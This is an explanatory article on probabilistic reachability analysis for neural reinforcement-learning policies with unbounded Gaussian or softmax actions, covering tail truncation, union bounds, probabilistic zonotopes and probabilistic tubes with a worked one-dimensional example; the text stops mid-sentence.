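# Handling unbounded Gaussian and softmax action distributions in reachability analysis of neural policies

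## Why a randomly acting policy defeats ordinary reachability analysis

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, shifting it towards actions that earn high reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the state of a system (such as a robot's joint angles, or a car's position and speed) to an action. The rule is usually a neural network, and the network often outputs a probability distribution over actions rather than a single action. The policy then draws its action at random from that distribution. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list several uses for this randomness, including exploring alternatives, coping with incomplete observations and learning continuous actions.

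*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal verification, which proves that a system meets its specification, from falsification, which searches for a counterexample and guarantees nothing if it finds none. Reachability analysis is a type of formal verification that computes a set containing every state the system can reach, then checks whether that set includes any state the system must avoid. This works for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But if the policy draws its actions from a distribution with unbounded tails, the computed set includes every state, so the policy fails the check however good it is.

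### Reachability when the network is deterministic

The policy and the system it controls, run together step by step, form a closed loop: the state fixes the action, and state and action together fix the next state. The reachable set at step t is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at that step. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write it as a recursion, R(t+1) = f(R(t)), where R(0) is the set of possible starting states and f is one step of the closed loop. Computing R(t) exactly is intractable for a neural network, so in practice the analysis computes a larger set that encloses it:

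1. Start from a simple set of states, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set. Everett and colleagues replace each nonlinear unit by a linear upper and a linear lower bound, which gives two linear functions of the state with the action always between them.
3. Push the set, with those bounds on the action, through the system's dynamics to get a set that encloses all possible next states.
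4. Repeat from the new set until the horizon, the number of steps the guarantee is to cover.

If none of the enclosing sets touches the unsafe states, the system is safe over the horizon. If any of them does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the system never reaches. Newer methods keep this structure. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the controller and propagating the dynamics for continuous-time systems, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) identifies the passage through the network's nonlinearities as the central difficulty.

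The running example is about as small as a closed loop can be. The state x is a single number and the action a moves it by a tenth of its size:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 a(t)

The state x starts within 0.2 of zero, and the system fails if |x| is 1 or more at any point in the 50-step horizon. Suppose the policy is deterministic and plays a = −2x. Then x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t), so the reachable set shrinks by a fifth at every step and the system is safe. After 50 steps, the set is an interval of half-width 0.000003.

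A careless analysis fails even here. Over the starting interval, the action lies between −0.4 and 0.4. If the analysis keeps only that range and ignores which action goes with which state, it must allow the action 0.4 at x = 0.2, and the interval grows to 0.24 when it should shrink to 0.16. It then grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and crosses the failure line at step 9. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this excess and use linear bounds to keep the link between state and action. Such looseness is common in reachability analysis and better bounds reduce it, but random policies cause a more serious problem.

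### Two random policies, and what they do to the set

For continuous actions the usual random policy is Gaussian. The network computes a mean and a standard deviation from the state, and the policy adds scaled noise:

a = mean(x) + sigma(x) · w

where w is a standard normal draw, fresh at every step. In the running example the mean is −2x, as before, and sigma is 0.5 everywhere. Substituting into the dynamics gives the closed loop

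x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 (−2x(t) + 0.5 w(t)) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.05 w(t)

A normal draw can take any real value. Large values are extremely rare, but reachability analysis records only whether a state is possible, not how likely it is. After a single step, the reachable set of the running example is therefore the entire real line. This set overlaps the failure region, so the analysis cannot show that the system is safe. The result is the same whether sigma is 0.0001, 0.5 or 5.

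The same problem arises in continuous time. If Brownian motion alone drives a state, its classical reachable set is the whole state space at any time after zero (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024, *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*). In a system with several state variables, the noise may take a few steps to spread from the variables that the action affects directly to the others, which delays the problem slightly.

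Existing tools allow noise, but it has to be bounded. Everett and colleagues allow disturbances of unknown distribution if their range is known and finite. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of admissible perturbations in its definition of the system and computes every successor that any perturbation in the set could cause. The definition allows this set to be the whole space, as Gaussian noise in every direction requires, but the set of successors is then also the whole space.

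For a finite menu of actions (left, right, stay) the usual random policy is softmax. The network gives each action i a score z_i, its logit, and the policy picks action i with probability

exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, because an exponential is never zero. Training can reduce the probability of a bad action to one in a billion, but not to zero. With n actions, each state has at most n successors, so the reachable set does not become infinite. But it must contain the results of every sequence of actions, and three actions over 50 steps give 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, sequences. The reachable set therefore doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities and is the same as if the actions were chosen arbitrarily.

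*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) demonstrates this in a simplified version of the climbing game Crazy Climber. A trained policy that always took its most probable action visited 8,192 states and had probability 0.0 of ever colliding with a falling object. When the same policy sampled its actions instead, the model grew to 40,960 states, as many as the game has with no policy, and the probability of an eventual collision was 1.0.

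### What the verification literature mostly covers

That gap matters because much of the literature analyses the most probable action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the network's outputs as a probability distribution over actions, then defines the policy as choosing the action with the highest probability. This definition is fine for a policy that chooses actions that way in deployment, but it describes a different controller from one that samples its actions.

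*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, by the strength of their guarantees, and by temporal scope. Most of the tools it tabulates are step-wise, meaning that they check a single decision of the network and ignore what happens next, whereas multi-step methods follow the closed loop. Its tool comparison covers robustness to sensor noise, without a closed loop, for discrete-action policies trained on tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, CartPole and LunarLander. The survey lists the lack of standardised benchmarks for multi-step verification as an open challenge, so there is no published ranking of the available tools on a Gaussian policy in a closed loop.

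Their example safety property is for a robot facing an obstacle, and it requires that "left" or "right" always outscores "forward". If the policy takes the top-scoring action, a proof of this property means the robot never drives forward into the obstacle. If the policy samples from a softmax over the same scores, the proof doesn't rule this out, because "forward" can score just below the top action and still have a probability of almost one half.

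### Two guarantees

When ordinary reachability analysis succeeds, it proves that no trajectory fails. Akinwande and colleagues express this as a requirement that the reachable set from all initial states not intersect the unsafe set at any step up to the horizon. The requirement covers every initial state and every admissible disturbance, and it involves no probabilities. The running example does not meet it because the noise is Gaussian.

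The guarantee still available for a random policy is that the failure probability is at most p. Bacci and Parker fix a number of steps and a threshold p, and require that from every starting state the probability of reaching a failure state within that many steps is at most p. This treats the starting state as a worst case and assigns probabilities only to the policy's draws. Researchers have tried to reach guarantees of this form by cutting off the tails of the distribution, bounding the accumulated noise, clipping or squashing the action, dividing the noise into cells, and branching over discrete actions.

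A failure probability for the whole run has to account for all the steps together, so bounding it is a stronger claim than bounding the failure probability at each step. Jafarpour and colleagues define a probabilistic reachable set at time t as a set that contains the state at that time with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.01 and there is one such set for each of 50 steps, the state is in its set with at least 99% probability at any given step, but the chance that it is outside its set at some step during the run could be as high as 50%.

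Probabilistic reachable sets are also newer than deterministic ones. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) notes that worst-case methods can handle bounded noise, though often with trivial or very conservative results, and that Gaussian noise can leave them with an unbounded set. In *Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances*, Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini (2025) still called constructing probabilistic reachable sets under unbounded noise an open problem. That seems too strong, since Jafarpour and colleagues had published a method for a large class of continuous-time systems the year before, but it suggests that the area is still unsettled.

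Simulation is an easier way to bound p, but it introduces a second probability, the chance that the simulated runs were unrepresentative. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) separates "single probability" guarantees, which rest on known properties of the noise, from "double probability" guarantees, which rest on samples. The number of runs also limits how small the bound can be. If N independent runs from one starting state produce no failure, the failure probability from that state is below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence, so a million runs without failure support a bound of about three in a million.

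### Why the horizon has to be finite

A probability guarantee for a Gaussian policy usually cannot hold over an infinite time horizon. Mestres and colleagues state that if the noise is unbounded, no controller can keep the state in the safe set at all times, because the state will leave in finite time with probability 1. They take this from *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, where Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explain that a draw from the tail of the distribution will eventually be large enough to push the system out of the safe set in one step.

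The earlier version is more careful because it specifies a bounded safe set and noise added directly to the state at every step. Both conditions matter. Noise that fades as the state nears its target, or that passes through an actuator with hard limits, does not necessarily force the state out of the safe set.

The running example meets the conditions. Among safe states, the next draw is least likely to carry x past −1 or 1 when x is zero. Failure from there requires a draw of at least 20 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 5.5 × 10^-89. So the probability of surviving T steps is at most (1 − 5.5 × 10^-89)^T, which goes to zero as T grows. Failure takes on the order of 10^32 steps on average, but over an infinite horizon its probability is exactly 1. The collision probability of 1.0 that Gross and Spieker computed for Crazy Climber likewise has no time limit.

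Over shorter horizons, the guarantee weakens gradually. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ from every state in the safe set, then a trajectory starting in that set stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. For δ = 0.001, this lower bound is about 95% for 50 steps and less than 1% for 5,000.

### The true failure probability of the running example

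Because the example is linear, its failure probability can be pinned down almost by hand. Unrolling x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.05 w(t) from the start gives

x(t) = 0.8^t x(0) + 0.05 (w(t−1) + 0.8 w(t−2) + … + 0.8^(t−1) w(0))

A weighted sum of independent normal draws is again normal. So x(t) has mean 0.8^t x(0) and variance 0.05² (1 − 0.64^t) / 0.36. The standard deviation starts at 0.05 and levels off at 1/12, about 0.083, because the pull towards zero removes old noise as fast as new noise arrives. The worst start is x(0) = 0.2 or its mirror image. From 0.2, the distance to the failure line at 1 develops as follows:

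| Step | Mean of x | Standard deviation | Distance to failure, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.050 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.072 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 0.042 | 0.081 | 11.76 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 12.0 |

Step 7 is the most dangerous because the noise has nearly reached its full spread and the mean has not quite returned to zero. At every step, both failure lines are at least 11.75 standard deviations from the mean, and a normal variable lands at least that far away, in either direction, with probability about 7 × 10^-32. By the union bound, the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the probability of failure over fifty steps is at most about 3.5 × 10^-30. Adding the actual tail probability at each step, instead of counting the worst one fifty times, lowers the bound to about 3 × 10^-31.

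This calculation doesn't work with a real neural network in the loop, because the mean action is a nonlinear function of the state and x(t) stops being normally distributed after the first step or two. General methods are therefore necessary, and it helps to test them on a case with a known answer, like this one. A method that gives 1% as an upper bound on this system's failure probability is correct, but the bound is too high by a factor of more than 10^27.

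## Cutting off the Gaussian tails and charging them to the failure probability

The simplest way to get a finite reachable set for a Gaussian policy is to exclude extreme draws and account for their probability separately. The analyst picks a cut-off k, measured in standard deviations, and treats the draws within it as a bounded disturbance that an adversary may choose, so ordinary reachability analysis applies. The analyst then adds the tail mass, which is the known probability of a draw beyond the cut-off, to the failure probability once per step. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* calls this approach "prevalent". The approach needs no new software, because any tool that accepts a bounded disturbance can compute the set.

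### The procedure and its proof

Take a policy with one action dimension, a = mean(x) + sigma(x) · w, and a horizon of T steps.

1. Choose k and compute the tail mass q(k) = 2(1 − Φ(k)), where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below k.
2. Let R(0) be the set of possible starting states.
3. At each step, compute a set R(t+1) that encloses every next state reachable from some x in R(t) with some w between −k and k.
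4. Check R(0), …, R(T) against the unsafe states. If any of them overlaps, the result is inconclusive for this k, and the analyst can try a smaller one.
5. If none overlaps, the failure probability is at most T · q(k).

For the proof, suppose all T draws stay within the cut-off. The state starts in R(0), and step 3 guarantees that a state in R(t) moves to a state in R(t+1), so the whole run stays inside the computed sets and is safe. A run can therefore fail only if at least one draw exceeds the cut-off. Each draw does so with probability q(k), so by the union bound the run fails with probability at most T · q(k).

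This argument does not require linear dynamics or a particular distribution of starting states. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the same implication for a controller with a noisy perception system, where the state can leave its worst-case reachable set only if the noise has already exceeded its bound at some step.

The union bound itself adds little conservatism. Because the policy's draws are independent, the exact probability that at least one of them exceeds the cut-off is 1 − (1 − q(k))^T. For 50 steps at k = 3, the exact probability is 0.126 and the union bound gives 0.135. At k = 4 the two agree to within 0.2%.

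### When sigma depends on the state

Many policies output sigma as well as the mean, so the amount of noise varies from state to state. The tail mass stays the same, because the cut-off applies to the standard normal draw w, whose distribution doesn't depend on the state. But the range of noise does change, so Step 3 needs an upper bound on sigma over R(t) to cover the noise at every state in it. It doesn't need a lower bound, because the range for a small sigma lies inside the range for a large one.

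Using the value of sigma at the centre of the set would invalidate the proof. If sigma in the running example were 0.5(1 + |x|), it would be 0.5 at the target and 1 at the failure line. An analysis that assumed 0.5 everywhere would allow the noise to move the state by at most 0.2 per step at k = 4. But at x = 0.8 sigma is 0.9, so a draw of 3 moves the state by 0.27. The set doesn't contain the resulting state, and the probability charged for the tails doesn't cover it either, because the draw is within the cut-off.

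The correct bound can be expensive. With this sigma, the half-width r of the set follows

r(t+1) = 0.8 r(t) + 0.05k (1 + r(t))

A wider reachable set includes states with more noise, which widens the set further. For k = 2 the half-width approaches 1, the failure line, and for k of 4 or more it grows without limit. The largest safe cut-off is thus about k = 2, where the tail probabilities sum to 2.3 over 50 steps. Because this exceeds 1, the bound on the failure probability is uninformative, even though the system spends nearly all its time close to zero, where sigma is barely above 0.5.

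### The running example

With sigma fixed at 0.5, the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.05 w(t). If |w| is at most k, the half-width of the reachable set follows r(t+1) = 0.8 r(t) + 0.05k, starting from 0.2. It settles where the shrinkage of 0.2r balances the noise of 0.05k, at r = 0.25k:

| Cut-off k | Limit of the half-width | Safe over 50 steps? | Tail mass per step | Tail charge over 50 steps |
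|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | yes | 0.046 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | yes | 0.0027 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 1.00 | yes, barely | 0.000063 | 0.0032 |
| 5 | 1.25 | no | 0.00000057 | 0.000029 |

At k = 4 the set approaches the failure line without touching it, and after 50 steps its half-width is 0.99999. Any noticeably larger cut-off lets the set cross the line. At k = 5 it crosses at step 7, so the tail probability of 0.000029 does not bound the failure probability. It covers only the draws left out of the set, and the set itself already contains failures. The best bound for this system is therefore 0.0032, from k = 4.

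This guarantees that the policy completes 50 steps safely with a probability of at least 99.68%, whereas the untruncated analysis gives no guarantee. The corresponding bound on the failure probability, 0.32%, is too high by a factor of about 10^28 or more, because the true failure probability is at most 3 × 10^-31.

The failure probability added by the cut tails grows in proportion to the horizon. At k = 4 the bound is 0.032 for 500 steps and 0.32 for 5,000, and it exceeds 1 beyond about 15,800 steps. A system with more room before the failure line could avoid this by raising k slightly. To hold the total at 0.0032, k has to grow from 4 to 4.5 for 500 steps and to 5 for 5,000. This slow growth is typical of union bounds. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) finds that extending a bound from one step to T steps in this way adds a term of order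 √(log T) to the radius, and warns that this can still be conservative for long tasks.

### Why the bound is so far from the true value

The set is too wide because it allows the noise to push the state in the same direction at every step. The adversary can bring x near 1 at k = 4 only by choosing w = 4 repeatedly, whereas independent draws partly cancel. With independent draws, the state has a standard deviation of 1/12, so the set's half-width of 0.25k is 3k standard deviations, or 12 at k = 4. A normal variable lands that far out with probability 4 × 10^-33, but the method adds 6 × 10^-5 to the failure probability at each step.

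The factor of 3 rises when past noise affects the state for longer, so tail-cutting is worst for slow systems with long horizons. For a closed loop x(t+1) = c · x(t) + noise, with c between 0 and 1, the factor is √((1 + c)/(1 − c)), which is 3 for c = 0.8 and 14 for c = 0.99. With no pull towards the target (c = 1), the factor after T steps is √T, or about 32 after 1,000 steps.

The set would be right if the policy in the example drew w once at the start and kept it for the whole run. The state would then drift towards 0.25w, and the run would fail if |w| exceeded 4. The method would count the tail probability of only one draw, giving 0.000063, which is almost exactly the true failure probability. All the excess in the original example comes from treating 50 separate draws as if they could all be extreme in the same direction.

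Adding the tail probability to the failure probability has a similar weakness, because it counts every draw beyond the cut-off as a failure. In the running example, a draw of 5 at x = 0 only moves the state to 0.25, from which it soon returns. Failing in one step from x = 0 would take a draw of 20.

The same problem appears in a more realistic system. *Zonotents* (Kousik, 2026) models an open cup of water that slides 40 cm across a table, with random errors in its acceleration. It truncates every error at 3 standard deviations and recomputes the state every hundredth of a second. The worst-case set reached at least three times the spill threshold for every plan, even for slides lasting two seconds, so worst-case analysis rejected them all. Under a bound that used the probabilities of the errors, a slide of 1.05 seconds met a 1% limit on spill probability, and its actual spill probability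 in simulation was 0.37%. Replacing part of that calculation with a plain union bound over the steps would have made the bound 2.4 times larger, which is again a minor loosening compared with a worst-case set that rules out every plan.

*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) reaches the same conclusion more generally. It bounds every noise vector with high probability and adds up the largest deviations that the bounded noise can cause. It describes the result as substantially more conservative than the paper's own bound on the accumulated noise.

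### Probabilistic zonotopes and once-only noise

Truncating Gaussian noise and accounting for the remainder predates neural policies. *Safety Assessment for Stochastic Linear Systems using Enclosing Hulls* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2009) applied the idea to linear systems with two inputs, a bounded one with no known distribution and Gaussian noise. The paper uses an extension of the zonotope, which is the set of points obtained by adding fixed vectors called generators to a centre, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A probabilistic zonotope has additional generators, each multiplied by a standard normal draw. To get a bounded set, the method replaces each normal draw with the interval from −γ to γ, where γ plays the role of k.

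Their bound on the probability of being in an unsafe set during a given time interval has two parts:

1 − erf(γ/√2)^(2n) + (probability that the truncated distribution assigns to the unsafe set)

Here n is the number of state dimensions, and erf(γ/√2) is the probability that a single normal draw lies within γ standard deviations of its mean. The exponent is 2n because the method truncates both the spread of the initial state and the noise that follows. An overlap between the set and the unsafe region adds to the failure probability, whereas in the basic procedure it makes the result inconclusive.

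Althoff and colleagues computed 500 time intervals for a random 100-dimensional system in 29 seconds, so the method is fast enough for high-dimensional systems. But the cut-off has to grow with the dimension to keep the tail probability small. With γ = 3, the tails add about 0.01 to the failure probability in two dimensions and 0.42 in 100. If the noise and the initial state are bounded and lie within the cut-off, the tails add nothing, and the method can prove that the failure probability is zero.

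The second part of their formula can also be loose. The bounded input may be anywhere in its range, so the method encloses all the Gaussians that input could produce in a single hull, which equals the Gaussian's peak density at every possible mean. Kousik reran their two-dimensional example with bounded noise and compared the bounds with a million simulated runs. The bound exceeded the simulated probability by at most 0.017 for truncated Gaussian noise and by up to 0.52 for uniform noise and a uniform initial state.

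Newer work uses the same truncation when the noise distribution is uncertain. In *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a deliberately wide probabilistic zonotope for the disturbance and shrink it using recorded trajectories. They then cut off the Gaussian part at a chosen confidence level and compute an ordinary reachable set for a linear system. An analyst of a neural policy doesn't need to estimate the distribution, because the network outputs its mean and sigma.

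Some high-probability bounds on a disturbance do not add to the failure probability at each step. In *Safe and Performant Control via Efficient Overapproximation of the Reachable Set*, Cao and Coogan (2025) consider a disturbance that is an unknown but fixed function of the state. Their bounds hold over the entire state space at once with a stated probability, and the resulting reachable set holds with the same probability regardless of the number of steps. This corresponds to the variant above in which the noise is drawn only once. It suits an unknown road surface, but when a policy samples a new action at every step, the probability of the tails cut off at each step must be added to the failure probability.

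Cao and Coogan also show that using several probability levels can work better than a single cut-off. They planned a simulated vehicle's path to a goal beside an obstacle, with the friction coefficient unknown, and tested each plan in 1,000 runs. A plan based on the full range of friction values reached the goal 580 times and never hit the obstacle. A plan based on a narrow central range reached the goal 719 times but hit the obstacle 256 times. A plan that weighted four nested ranges together reached the goal 651 times and never hit the obstacle. This improves the choice of actions, but a proof still has to use one range and its probability.

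### Many action dimensions

A robot usually has several actuators, so the policy draws a vector w of m independent standard normal values at each step. The cut-off is then a region in m dimensions whose shape matters.

A box requires every component of w to lie between −k and k. It contains the vector with probability erf(k/√2)^m, as Althoff and colleagues note for their confidence sets. If the permitted tail mass per step is δ, solving for k gives

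k = √2 · erf⁻¹((1 − δ)^(1/m))

Kousik uses this formula, as do Modares and colleagues. The alternative is to restrict w to a ball of radius ρ. The squared length of w follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, and ρ² is the value it exceeds with probability δ. Multiplying each component by its own sigma turns the ball into an ellipsoid in the space of actions.

Suppose the horizon is 1,000 steps and the total budget 0.01, so that δ = 0.00001 per step. The regions then have these sizes, in standard deviations:

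| Action dimensions | Half-width of the box | Distance to a corner of the box | Radius of the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| 80 | 5.3 | 47 | 12.1 |

As the dimension grows, the half-width of the box hardly changes, but its corners move far away. In 80 dimensions a typical draw has a length of about 9, the square root of 80, and almost no draw is longer than 12.1. But the box allows the adversary to pick a vector of length 47 by setting all 80 components to their limits. Most of the box's volume consists of vectors that are almost never drawn. Kousik compared a box and an ellipsoid that each hold 99.9% of a Gaussian state distribution, and the box had 1.1 times the volume of the ellipsoid in two dimensions and 14 times in ten. For the 80-dimensional regions in the table, the ratio is about 10^23.

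The box is better when only one actuator moves a given state variable, because it extends to 5.3 along each axis and the ellipsoid extends to 12.1. If all 80 actuators move the variable equally, the largest total push is 80 × 5.3, or about 423, for the box and √80 × 12.1, or about 108, for the ellipsoid. The two sets allow the same largest push at about five equally strong actuators.

An analyst can also intersect the two regions. Giving each half of the allowed failure probability raises the box's half-width only to 5.4 and the ellipsoid's radius to 12.2, and by the union bound the draw lies in the intersection with the required probability. The intersection is harder to compute with, because a zonotope can represent the box exactly but can only approximate the ellipsoid.

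The radius of the ellipsoid grows with the number of dimensions much faster than with the horizon. For noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* gives a sufficient radius of the form

√(σ² (ε₁ n + ε₂ log(T/δ)))

where n is the dimension of the noise, σ measures its size, δ is here the budget for the whole run, and ε₁ and ε₂ are constants. Doubling the number of actuators adds as much under the root as was already there for the dimension, whereas doubling the number of steps adds only a constant.

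### Spending the budget unevenly

The cut-off can differ between steps. The proof works for any schedule k(0), …, k(T−1) fixed in advance, and the total charge is q(k(0)) + … + q(k(T−1)). Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025), in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a total risk of ε over N steps into equal parts of ε/N, which they call "the simplest choice". They use this division to design a controller that keeps the risk of each step below its share, but the risks add up in the same way.

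An uneven schedule helps a little in the running example. The set starts with a half-width of 0.2 and has room to grow, so the early steps can use wider cut-offs, which have smaller charges. The best schedule starts at about 4.6, falls to 4 over the first dozen steps and stays there, lowering the total charge from 0.0032 to about 0.0026. The gain is small because once the set has nearly reached the failure line, each step can use a cut-off of only about 4.

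The gain is larger if the property concerns only the last step, for example whether the state is within 1 of the target at step 50. Each step multiplies earlier noise by 0.8, so the early noise has almost vanished by then, and the analysis can allow very large early draws while barely enlarging the final set. If the cut-offs fall gradually to 3.8 at the last step, the total charged to the failure probability is about 0.00075, roughly a quarter of the total under the even schedule.

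In high dimensions, the budget can also differ between actuators, with narrower cut-offs for those that affect safety most. But cut-offs change slowly with the budget. Around k = 5, an actuator that receives ten times as much of the budget can reduce its cut-off by only about 0.5.

The allowed failure probability can also cover leaving out unlikely states instead of unlikely draws. Kousik simulated a robot passing between two obstacles, with truncated Gaussian noise in its tracking error, and removed up to 0.1% of the probability from the computed set after each of 12 steps. The probability of ever leaving the reduced sets was therefore at most 1.2%, and between 0.76% and 0.79% of simulated runs left them. At that risk, safe passage could be proved with the reduced sets for gaps of 0.56 to 0.60 m, whereas the full worst-case set needed 0.97 m. Cutting the tails of each draw still leaves rare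 combinations of draws in the set, and this method removes some of them. Kousik's proof covers only linear systems, and a neural policy generally makes the closed loop nonlinear.

### Truncating the policy itself

The tail charge exists because the deployed policy can produce draws that the set leaves out. If the policy cannot produce them, no charge is due. A designer can arrange this by sampling from a truncated normal distribution, which has the shape of the Gaussian between two limits l and u and is zero elsewhere. Its density is

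f(a) / (F(u) − F(l)) for a between l and u

where f is the density of the original Gaussian and F(a) its probability of a value below a. Dividing by F(u) − F(l), the probability inside the limits, makes the total equal to 1 again. To draw a sample, the program takes a uniform random number y between 0 and 1 and computes

a = F⁻¹(F(l) + y (F(u) − F(l)))

In the running example, truncating at 4 standard deviations restricts the action to the range from −2x − 2 to −2x + 2. The half-width of the reachable set then stays below 1, so the truncated system is certain to remain safe over an infinite horizon. But under the original Gaussian policy, the system eventually fails with probability 1.

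The guarantee applies only to the truncated controller. If an analyst deploys the original Gaussian policy without adding the tail probability to the failure bound, the guarantee does not cover that policy. The two controllers are close when k is large. Over T steps, the original policy's failure probability is at most the truncated policy's plus T · q(k), where q(k) is the probability of sampling an action from the removed tails at a given step. The truncated policy's failure probability is at most the original's divided by (1 − q(k))^T, which is an increase of 0.3% for k = 4 and T = 50.

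The difference matters more when the limits come from a safety requirement and remove much of the distribution's probability. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) study this case in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*. At each state, reachability analysis supplies a set of safe actions, and the policy samples from its Gaussian truncated to that set. If the set contains only 1% of the original probability, truncation multiplies the density of every remaining action by 100. A training algorithm that still uses the original density computes its updates from the wrong probabilities.

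When the safe actions form a box and the action dimensions are independent, the formulas above are exact and apply to each dimension separately. The probability inside a general polytope has no simple formula, so Stolz and colleagues approximate it using the largest box they can fit inside the polytope, the smallest box around it, or a weighted average of the two. To sample from a polytope, they draw from the ordinary Gaussian until a draw lands inside. In their timing test, they stop after 100 failed attempts and switch to a random walk within the polytope, which is slower but cannot get stuck.

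They tested the method with two standard training algorithms, PPO and SAC, on three tasks, with ten training runs per algorithm. In Seeker-2D and Seeker-3D an agent has to reach a goal among obstacles, and in Quadrotor it has to stabilise a drone:

- In both Seeker tasks, policies trained with the original density struggled or failed to learn. In Seeker-2D the approximation by the surrounding box gave the highest returns with both algorithms, and in Seeker-3D it did so with SAC.
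- In Quadrotor, the exact formulas for boxes gave the highest returns with PPO and were among the best two methods with SAC. Box-truncated policies trained with the original density failed with both algorithms.
- There was one exception. In Quadrotor with PPO and polytopes, the original density did slightly better than the approximations.

The surrounding box did well in training even though it was usually the least accurate of the three approximations in a separate numerical test. Stolz and colleagues suspect that very small probabilities make the calculation unstable and that slightly overestimating them helps.

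Truncation thus works when it is part of a policy's design and training takes it into account. It is less useful for certifying a policy that someone else has already trained and deployed. It also moves much of the work to a separate reachability analysis, which has to supply the safe action sets and requires known dynamics and, in Quadrotor, bounded external noise. For box-shaped sets, truncation adds minimal computation to training. For polytopes, computing each surrounding box requires solving two linear programs per action dimension.

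### The finite range of software samplers

Every Gaussian policy that runs on a computer is already truncated in a sense, because a program can return only finitely many values. The Box–Muller method, a common way to generate normal draws, takes two uniform random numbers U and V between 0 and 1 and returns

w = √(−2 ln U) · cos(2πV)

The largest results come from the smallest values of U. If U has 32 random bits, its smallest non-zero value is 2^-32, and w cannot exceed √(64 ln 2), or about 6.66 standard deviations. With 64 bits the limit is about 9.4.

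A proof can cut off the tails at this limit without adding to the failure probability, but it then applies only to a particular program. It has to establish which sampler the deployed software uses, how many random bits the sampler consumes, how it rounds, and what it does when U is exactly zero, where the formula gives infinity. A change of library or hardware could invalidate the proof.

The benefit is usually negligible. An ideal normal draw exceeds 6.66 standard deviations with probability 3 × 10^-11, so the proof lowers the bound on the failure probability by about 1.4 × 10^-9 over 50 steps. If the set is safe at k = 6.66, adding that amount to the bound is easier than verifying the sampler. If it isn't, the sampler's limit doesn't help, as in the running example, where the set at that cut-off would have a half-width of 1.67.

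The limit does matter over an unlimited horizon. If sigma in the running example were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the half-width at k = 6.66 would approach 0.83. A program with the 32-bit sampler could then never fail, while the same policy with ideal Gaussian noise would still fail eventually with probability 1.

Very small probabilities are also harder to interpret when the sampler is finite. The figure of 3 × 10^-31 for the running example assumes perfectly normal and independent draws. A pseudorandom generator produces a fixed sequence from its seed, and no test of its output could confirm the assumption to that precision. A bound of 0.0032 is far less sensitive to such details because it depends on how often draws exceed 4 standard deviations, which a few million samples can check.

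## Bounding the accumulated noise with a probabilistic tube

Truncation gives a loose bound because it must cover the case where every draw pushes the state in the same direction. Bounding the combined effect of all the draws avoids this. Jafarpour and colleagues developed such a method for continuous time and adapted it to discrete steps in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*.

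The method compares a noisy trajectory with the noise-free trajectory from the same starting state. A probabilistic tube is a band of radius r(t) around the noise-free trajectory that contains the whole noisy trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. Widening the noise-free reachable set at time t by r(t) therefore gives a set that contains the noisy state with at least the same probability. Ordinary tools for neural networks can compute the noise-free set, so r(t) is the only new quantity needed.

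### Sub-Gaussian noise and the bound

The noisy closed-loop system is X(t+1) = f(X(t)) + w(t), and the same system without noise is x(t+1) = f(x(t)), with x(0) = X(0). The theorem requires two assumptions.

The first is a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far apart one noise-free step can move two states: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. If L is below 1, the system is contracting, so any two noise-free trajectories approach each other.

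The second is that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. A random vector w is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if its mean is zero and

E[exp(λ⟨ℓ, w⟩)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)

for every number λ and every unit vector ℓ, where ⟨ℓ, w⟩ is the component of w in the direction ℓ. For a single Gaussian variable the two sides are equal and σ² is the variance. Any bounded noise with mean zero also qualifies.

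Under these assumptions, at any given step t and with probability at least 1 − δ,

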